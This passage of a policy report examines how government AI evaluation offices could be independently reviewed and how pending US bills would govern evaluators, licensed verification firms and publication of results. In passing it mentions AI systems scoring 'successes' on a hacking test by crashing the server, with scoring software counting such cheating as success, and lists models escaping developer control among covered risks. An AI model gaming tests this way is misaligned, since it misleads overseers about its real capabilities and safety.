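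Peer reviewers also spend much more time checking whether an office followed its procedures than whether its conclusions were true, so an office with complete files could pass even if its conclusions were wrong. Rymer told the senators that a peer review "is not designed to assess the reliability of individual reports". To do that, the team would have to repeat the audit, which he considered inefficient and probably impossible.

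The records still matter. A plan approved only four days before the report came out can't have guided the work, and a missing check makes errors more likely to reach the reader. For audits of past events, a reviewer may not be able to do much more than examine the records.

Reviewers of an AI office could do much more. If the office saved its transcripts, they could rescore a sample of the model's answers without seeing the original scores. A second scorer might find, for example, that some successes on a hacking test came from crashing the server. Reviewers could also rerun a test on an open-weight model, or on a closed model if the developer still offered the same version. GAGAS does not require these checks, so an AI office that copied the audit version of peer review exactly would lose much of its value.

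A three-year cycle also looks slow for AI. A review of an office's 2024 tests would provide little evidence of how it evaluated the agents of 2026.

Some things reviewers examine change more slowly, such as who can stop a report and whether anyone reads the transcripts. The office's own yearly evaluation would fill part of the gap, but DCAA's experience suggests that it is a poor substitute for outside review. An AI office could instead have reviewers examine two or three evaluations every year, for about the same total cost as seven or eight every third year. It could also call reviewers in after any serious incident or withdrawn report.

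More frequent reviews would also help with follow-up. A CIGIE team does not monitor whether an office carries out its recommendations, and the next team may not arrive for three years. IGs complained about this in their answers to *Audit Committee –Peer Review Guide*, CIGIE's questionnaire about the 2009 guide. They also complained that there was no guidance on samples and no way to settle disagreements. Since 2010, a law has required IGs to report the status of peer review recommendations twice a year. These reports document delays, but the office under review writes them.

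### Joint tests and replication

Neither CAISI nor UK AISI appears to have published an outside review of how it works. The two have tested models together, most recently Kimi K3, and have jointly tested at least one model before its release. The international network of government AI institutes has also run joint exercises, including one in 2025 that Kenya took part in.

These exercises help the offices compare methods, and a foreign partner may object to a bad test or a misleading sentence. But unlike peer review, the exercises examine a model rather than an office. In the Kimi K3 study, neither institute rated the other's quality system or set out to report whether the other had managed its staff's conflicts of interest, read enough transcripts in earlier evaluations or given in to pressure over a different report.

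Two offices that work together can also make the same mistake. If they use the same scoring software and it counts an AI system's cheating as success, their agreement doesn't make the result more reliable. Each office also has a reason to defend the report because its name is on it. Under GAGAS, an institute that co-wrote an evaluation should not select it for peer review and review it.

Outside replication comes closer to checking whether a result is true. Anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.2 and run a public benchmark on it. If their results were very different from CAISSI's, the center would need to explain why. Outsiders could not replicate most tests of unreleased models, or tests that use secret questions, such as DualChem's. Even a perfect replication would show only that one result was sound, and would not reveal a report that the office finished but never published.

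Peer reviewers could find such a report if they sampled from the right list, which at the US center should include every evaluation that staff began, published or not. If they sampled only published reports, the center could pass without anyone examining the reports that officials held back after the June 2026 directive. GAO already lets reviewers include abandoned audits in their sample, but it doesn't require them to choose any.

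### Who could review an AI evaluation office?

Each obvious candidate for reviewer lacks something. The table assumes a review of CAISSI. For a British body, the equivalent of GAO would be the National Audit Office, which audits government departments for Parliament.

| Reviewer | Competence | Independence | Access to secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | Strong on evidence and quality systems; would need help with elicitation and scoring | Outside the executive branch, though members of Congress may want a particular result | Cleared staff and broad legal rights to agency records |
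| Commerce Department IG | Similar to GAO's, with a smaller pool of staff | Legal protections, but the president can remove the IG | Direct access to the department's records |
| National laboratory | Strong on weapons, computing and measurement; less used to auditing an office | Depends on the executive branch for money, and may have helped to write the tests | Very good, including classified facilities |
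| Foreign AI institute | The closest match in day-to-day work | Free of American officials, but a regular partner that may want the center's cooperation | Limited to what the two governments agree to share |
| Cleared academics | Strong on machine learning and statistics | Varies; some have grants from AI companies or hope to work there | Possible, but clearances take time and many researchers lack them |

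Foreign peer review has a precedent among national audit offices. GAO's *2023 Peer Review* (2023) records that Norway's national audit office signed the agreement for the review of GAO on behalf of the review team. But national audit offices have far more potential partners than AI institutes do. If the American and British institutes were the only two able to review each other, each would know that the other would review it next. An institute from a third country could break this reciprocity, but it might lack experience with the most advanced models.

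The laboratories would be most useful for reviewing the chemical, biological and nuclear tests, because few others can tell a harmless error in a model's answer from one that would ruin a weapon. For the same reason, the center will probably ask them to help design those tests. A laboratory that helped design them would face a self-review threat and should leave that part of the review to someone else.

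GAGAS requires the peer review team to be competent as a whole, so its members can come from different organisations. GAO could lead the review, choose the sample and sign the report. A foreign evaluator and two or three academics with security clearances could rescore transcripts and try to improve on the center's prompts. GAO would have to check these specialists for conflicts of interest involving the center or the developers. It would also need to take the specialists' objections seriously, since an auditor could otherwise pass a well-documented evaluation that an experienced evaluator considered hopeless.

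This would take a lot of work. If all seven members of Rymer's team had worked full-time, their review of 12 audit reports would have taken up to 28 months of staff time. The American center is small, and a review on that scale would distract the people it most needs for testing. Reviewers could reduce the burden by starting with two recent evaluations, one that found a danger and one that did not, and expanding the sample if they found serious problems.

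The reviewers would also need a standard to apply. The team that reviewed SIGAR could compare its audits with GAGAS and the office's own manual, but AI evaluators have only provisional guidance. The center would first have to write down its rules on matters such as access, scoring and approval. Reviewers could then check whether the rules were good enough and whether staff followed them.

Finally, much of the evidence belongs partly to the companies. Transcripts may contain trade secrets, and a developer that let the center see a model may not have agreed to let a Norwegian auditor or a professor see the results. Before testing begins, the center could add a clause to each access agreement that allows outside reviewers under the same confidentiality duties as its own staff. If a developer refused, the reviewers should name the excluded evaluations where security allowed, as GAO's rules on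 scope limitations would suggest, and say how much of the center's work they could not examine.

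## Proposals for writing independence into law

Several bills in Congress would write rules for AI evaluators into law. A statute would be harder to drop than a clause in an access agreement, which lasts only as long as both sides keep the agreement. None of the bills appears to have passed either chamber by early December 2026. Unfinished bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

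### A statute for the US center

In June the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 to approve the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), which would give the US center its own statute. In August Modern Action, a website that tracks bills, still listed that vote as the latest action.

The committee worked from the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which would require the Commerce Secretary to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST. The Secretary could no longer close the center, but the law would expire after five years.

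Under the bill, the Secretary would appoint the staff and the director, who must be qualified for the job. The bill sets no term of office for the director and requires neither notice nor a reason for dismissal, so another director could lose the post after four days. Of GAO's seven safeguards, the bill clearly provides only protection from abolition. Congress would get a yearly report, but the Secretary would submit it.

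The right to publish is just as weak. The director "may" publish an evaluation if the director thinks it appropriate. The clause names the director and not the Secretary, which helps a little because a director under pressure to stay silent could cite it. But the bill does not forbid an order like the one of June 2026, and the Secretary could dismiss a director who resisted. An earlier draft from the House Science Committee required the center to publish its standards and guidelines, but the substitute dropped that duty. The substitute also sends the center's publications through NIST's internal review, which could catch errors but gives NIST's leaders another chance to delay a report.

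The center would need a company's consent to publish information that the company had provided. It is unclear whether this requirement covers test results. The center produces those itself, but a developer could argue that they count as information it provided because they came from a model it supplied. One sentence in the bill could make clear that the center may publish test results without consent.

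The same clause stops any government from using the information to regulate the company's related activities. That should make developers more willing to cooperate. But if the center found a dangerous flaw in a model it had tested by agreement, the government might not be able to use the finding to restrict the model.

The bill is stronger on the center's work and influence. The director would have to evaluate American models as well as those from foreign adversaries, although the center could still choose to publish only the foreign results. The director would also have a place in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. This would give the center some of the influence people hope to gain from informal ties with the White House, but the terms would be public.

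The bill authorises $20 million a year, about twice the center's regular budget, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Obernolte, the sponsor, called the amount "insufficient", according to Roll Call. Transformer reports that a House procedural rule kept the committee from authorising more. Under the bill, the Secretary "may" study moving the center out of NIST, but only to another part of the Commerce Department. Transformer describes the bill as calling for this study, but it is optional.

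The bill does not provide for outside review of the center's work. A Senate bill, S. 3952, would require reporting and audits by GAO and an inspector general, according to congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). Those audits would provide outside review if they covered the center's evaluations.

### Private evaluators under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would have private firms do most of the checking. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In October, Kalkar and colleagues still listed the bill's status as introduced.

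The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its requirements increase with a company's size. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion.

Every large developer would hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own published safety framework. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on the result. The auditor would have to disclose conflicts of interest among the staff who did the work. The developer would have to give the auditor access to its unredacted records but could forbid taking notes or keeping copies. This would protect the developer's secrets but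 make it hard for the auditor to document the audit well enough for an outsider to follow.

Very large developers would also hire an independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. An IVO would need a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. It would report at least every six months, and its lead partner would certify each time that the IVO had no conflicts of interest. Like an auditor under GAGAS, it would have to describe any material limit on its access.

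The IVO would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. This would make it harder for a company to bargain over a bad finding before the government sees it, as contractors did with DCAA. But the text does not prohibit an IVO from showing the company a draft first.

A developer that refused access would face a fine of up to $1 million a day. The maximum fine is about 22% of average daily revenue for a company with $5 billion in revenue over three years, and about 2% for one with $50 billion. The larger company might willingly pay that to keep a damaging record private for a few weeks.

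The bill bans pay that depends on results only in its section on yearly compliance audits. For IVOs, it leaves conflicts of interest and funding to regulations that the Under Secretary would write within 180 days. The developer would also choose its own IVO, so a strict IVO could lose the client.

The bill does give IVOs a reason to be strict. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence of an IVO that verified a model with inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. An IVO could therefore lose its whole business for missing a danger, but would lose only one client for upsetting a developer. This incentive is weakened by the fact that a missed danger may not come to light for years, if ever, while a client may leave within a month. The bill also makes IVOs immune from nearly all lawsuits over a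 catastrophe, which should help small firms enter the market but removes another reason to be careful.

IVOs must also make a very hard judgment, because safeguards are "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose an IVO expects a model to save 50 lives through medical research but fears that it could contribute to an attack that kills 10,000 people. The model passes if the chance of the attack is 1 in 1,000, an expected loss of 10 lives, but fails if the chance is 1 in 100, an expected loss of 100 lives. No current test can tell those two probabilities apart. Even if the estimates were perfect, it would be odd to ask a private firm to decide how much risk of a mass-casualty attack the public should accept in return for better medicine.

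### The office that would license them

The Under Secretary would write the rules for IVOs, grant and revoke their licences, and settle disputes over what a developer may redact from a public report. The bill sets almost no comparable rules for the Under Secretary's own office.

| | The center (H.R. 9363) | The Under Secretary (H.R. 9925) | IVOs (H.R. 9925) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | At the Commerce Secretary's discretion | At the Commerce Secretary's discretion | Loss of licence on listed grounds |
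| Funding | Authorises $20 million a year | Fees for registering developers; no other money authorised | Developers pay; IVOs report their sources of income |
| Conflicts of interest | General federal law only | General federal law only | Proof of independence from the industry; a certificate with each report |
| Competence | A qualified director; up to 15 highly paid experts | No stated qualifications | Review of staff qualifications before licensing |
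| Access | Voluntary agreements | Unredacted IVO reports and supporting material | Unredacted records, staff and systems |
| Publication | Optional | A yearly summary of incidents for Congress and the president, without names | The developer publishes a redacted report within 30 days |
| Outside review | None | None | A yearly GAO report; repeat assessments if the Under Secretary orders them |

The bill sets a higher standard of independence for IVOs, which are private firms, than for the Under Secretary, who decides whether they may operate. GAO would report every year on whether IVOs were independent of the AI industry. It would not have to examine whether the Under Secretary was independent of the industry, or of a Secretary who wanted a particular company to do well. General law would still apply, so the Commerce IG could audit the Under Secretary's office, and federal rules on financial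 interests would bind its staff.

The Under Secretary would also have little say in an emergency. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend the model after consulting the Under Secretary, whose agreement is not required. The Secretary must notify Congress within three days of issuing an order, but the bill requires no notice if the Secretary takes no action.

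State attorneys general provide a partial remedy, because the president cannot dismiss them and those who opt in would also receive the IVOs' reports and referrals. However, the bill would stop states from imposing their own rules on AI developers about catastrophic-risk disclosure, auditing and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Trahan's office names laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets. The Illinois law requires yearly audits of large developers from 2028, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Developers would have a single set of rules to follow, but state officials could no longer act under such rules if the Commerce Department failed to act.

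The larger Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June, would have had the center license IVOs. It too would have let the Commerce Secretary appoint the center's director, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Having the center both evaluate AI systems and license IVOs would give the licensing office technical skill. But an IVO whose results contradicted the center's would then depend on the center for its licence.

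### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Nobody has introduced it. Under the bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

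Much of the press coverage concerned the threshold for blocking a model, which is an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The FRONTIER Act uses the same numbers. The drafts differ more in which risks they cover. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of Politico's reporting, Anthropic's draft covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control. The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

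The drafts also differ on when the reporting period starts. Both give evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent danger, counted from the end of the assessment in Anthropic's draft and from when they identify the danger in the FRONTIER Act. If an evaluator identified a danger on day 5 of a 30-day assessment, the FRONTIER Act would require a report by day 8 and Anthropic's draft by day 33.

The draft would also require the government to persuade a court before it could block a model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies". The company later promised to revise the wording on state laws.

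Registering evaluators instead of licensing them would let new ones start quickly and prevent the government from denying licences to its critics. But little would then stop a developer from hiring the least demanding firm on the register. A court hearing would protect a company that had merely annoyed the administration, as Anthropic has. The company that wrote the draft would be among those that benefit most from both registration and court hearings.

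### Who should choose the evaluator

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies and assign an auditor to each job. Because developers would no longer choose their auditors, an auditor could publish a harsh report without losing the next contract.

The plan's main weakness is that the fees would be opt-in. A developer that expected a bad report could stay out, much as a developer with a dangerous model gains by withholding access today. Companies might still join if customers or insurers demanded it. The Federation also argues that recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Trump v. Slaughter*, will erode the independence of federal agencies, and that Congress should therefore rely on private auditors under federal oversight. But the clearinghouse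 would be federal too, so whoever controlled it could steer a favoured company towards a lenient auditor. Random assignment among qualified auditors would reduce that risk.

Kalkar and colleagues also suggest that when a finding is disputed, a fund administrator should pick a different IVO to review it and pay that IVO from a reserve, so that neither the developer nor the original evaluator controls the second opinion. They adapted the idea from Britain's financial regulator. Two of the four are affiliated with a company that evaluates AI, and all four with a foundation for independent AI evaluation, a field that would benefit from a larger market.

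The Federation of American Scientists' other plan would have federally funded research centers assess the classified standards under Executive Order 14409. The federation modelled the plan on FedRAMP, a programme in which outside assessors examine cloud services before federal agencies decide whether to use them. It accepts that another layer of review would take time and money, but expects both to be manageable. The research centers would gain work and influence. The plan would also have NIST publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to powerful models, which would make government favouritism in choosing them easier to notice.

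### Three designs compared

These proposals and related ideas amount to three designs: a protected office inside a department, an agency outside the departments (possibly one that answers to Congress), and government-licensed private evaluators. The judgments in the table are rough.

| | Office inside a department | Separate or legislative agency | Licensed private evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $20 million to $100 million a year in recent proposals | The same testing, plus a new administration | Mostly the developers' money, plus a licensing office |
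| Speed | Fast, because the center already has staff and agreements | Probably years | Up to about two years before the first compulsory report |
| Secrecy | Existing clearances and classified facilities | Harder for a legislative body, which may have to fight for access | More firms hold each company's secrets |
| Democratic control | A Secretary answers for it | Congress or the president answers for it | Voters can reach it only through the licensing rules |

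The two-year figure follows from the deadlines in the FRONTIER Act. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules. Very large developers then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an IVO, which has six months to report. Frontier models change a great deal in two years, so Congress would need an interim measure.

#### An office inside a department

An office close to decision-makers can warn them quickly and show them classified evidence. Such an office already exists, and improving it would take only a few pages of law. If it performs badly, voters know whom to blame.

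The Commerce Department promotes American business, and a director whom the Secretary can dismiss at will has a reason to be careful about criticizing American models. Requiring notice to Congress before a dismissal, as the law does for inspectors general, would help only if presidents obeyed the rule. Congress might do better to protect the evaluations themselves by setting a deadline for publishing each one or for sending legislators the classified version and the reason for any delay.

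#### An agency outside the departments

None of the bills described here would create one. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving the center to the Energy, State or War Department, mainly because of Commerce's conflicting mission. Energy has national security expertise and supercomputing agreements with AI companies. Every department has interests of its own, though, and the War Department also buys AI. A stand-alone executive agency would avoid those departmental interests, but after *Slaughter* the president could probably still dismiss its head.

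An office under Congress would also escape that power, and could publish a finding that embarrassed the administration. GAO is the obvious model. Such an office could not order a company to withhold a model, but the center cannot do so either. A more serious objection is that developers might hesitate to give unreleased models to a body that serves 535 politicians, some of whom represent the companies' home districts. Congress could also cut the office's budget after an unwelcome report. And the office would have to recruit from the same small group of experts, possibly by hiring away the center's staff.

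#### Licensed private evaluators

Private firms can pay salaries much closer to the industry's, and several firms might notice what a single office missed. Under the FRONTIER Act, they would also have a legal right to records that the center can only request. White House officials needed only a directive to pause the center's reports in June 2026, but they would have no such authority over an IVO, whose report the developer must publish.

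A clearinghouse could largely remove the usual objection that the developer pays the evaluator, but it could not quickly enlarge the supply of evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues describe evaluators as a small group that overlaps heavily with the companies' own staff and contractors. Some of the researchers they cite fear a "monoculture" in which everyone has similar ideas about the risks. Even if many firms were licensed, they might all overlook the same flaw if their staff were former colleagues.

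The government could also threaten an IVO's independence. The bill covers independence from the AI industry but not from the administration. An Under Secretary who disliked a finding could decide that the IVO's methods had become obsolete, which is one of the grounds for revoking its licence. The IVO could presumably go to court, but it might lose its clients while it waited for a ruling. Other evaluators might then word their findings more cautiously.

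Private evaluators are a poor substitute for a trustworthy public office because somebody in government still has to decide who is competent, check their work and act on their warnings. That official needs technical advice from people who don't work for the developers. It would probably be better to keep the center, let it repeat a sample of the IVOs' tests, and give the licensing to a different office. IVOs would supply the access and staff that the center lacks, and the center could expose an IVO that was too easy on its client.

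The House Science Committee has also approved a modest proposal to let NIST fund independent AI testing by universities and nonprofits, in the *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* for another bill, H.R. 9334. These testers would not have an IVO's access to company records, but neither a developer nor a licensing official would choose their conclusions.

Political support for these proposals is uncertain. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reported that 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, founded a caucus on AI safety in November. The White House still opposes regulating AI, but it might object less to rules for the government's own evaluators, since these place no new duty on any company.

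If the sponsors have to reintroduce their bills in January, they could fix the worst gaps with short amendments. In H.R. 9363, they could change "may" to "shall" in the publication clause, with an exception for classified details, and have GAO review the center's work. In the FRONTIER Act, they could extend the ban on result-based pay to IVOs, add the Under Secretary's office to GAO's yearly report, and require the Secretary to tell Congress when an IVO's warning has gone unanswered for a week.
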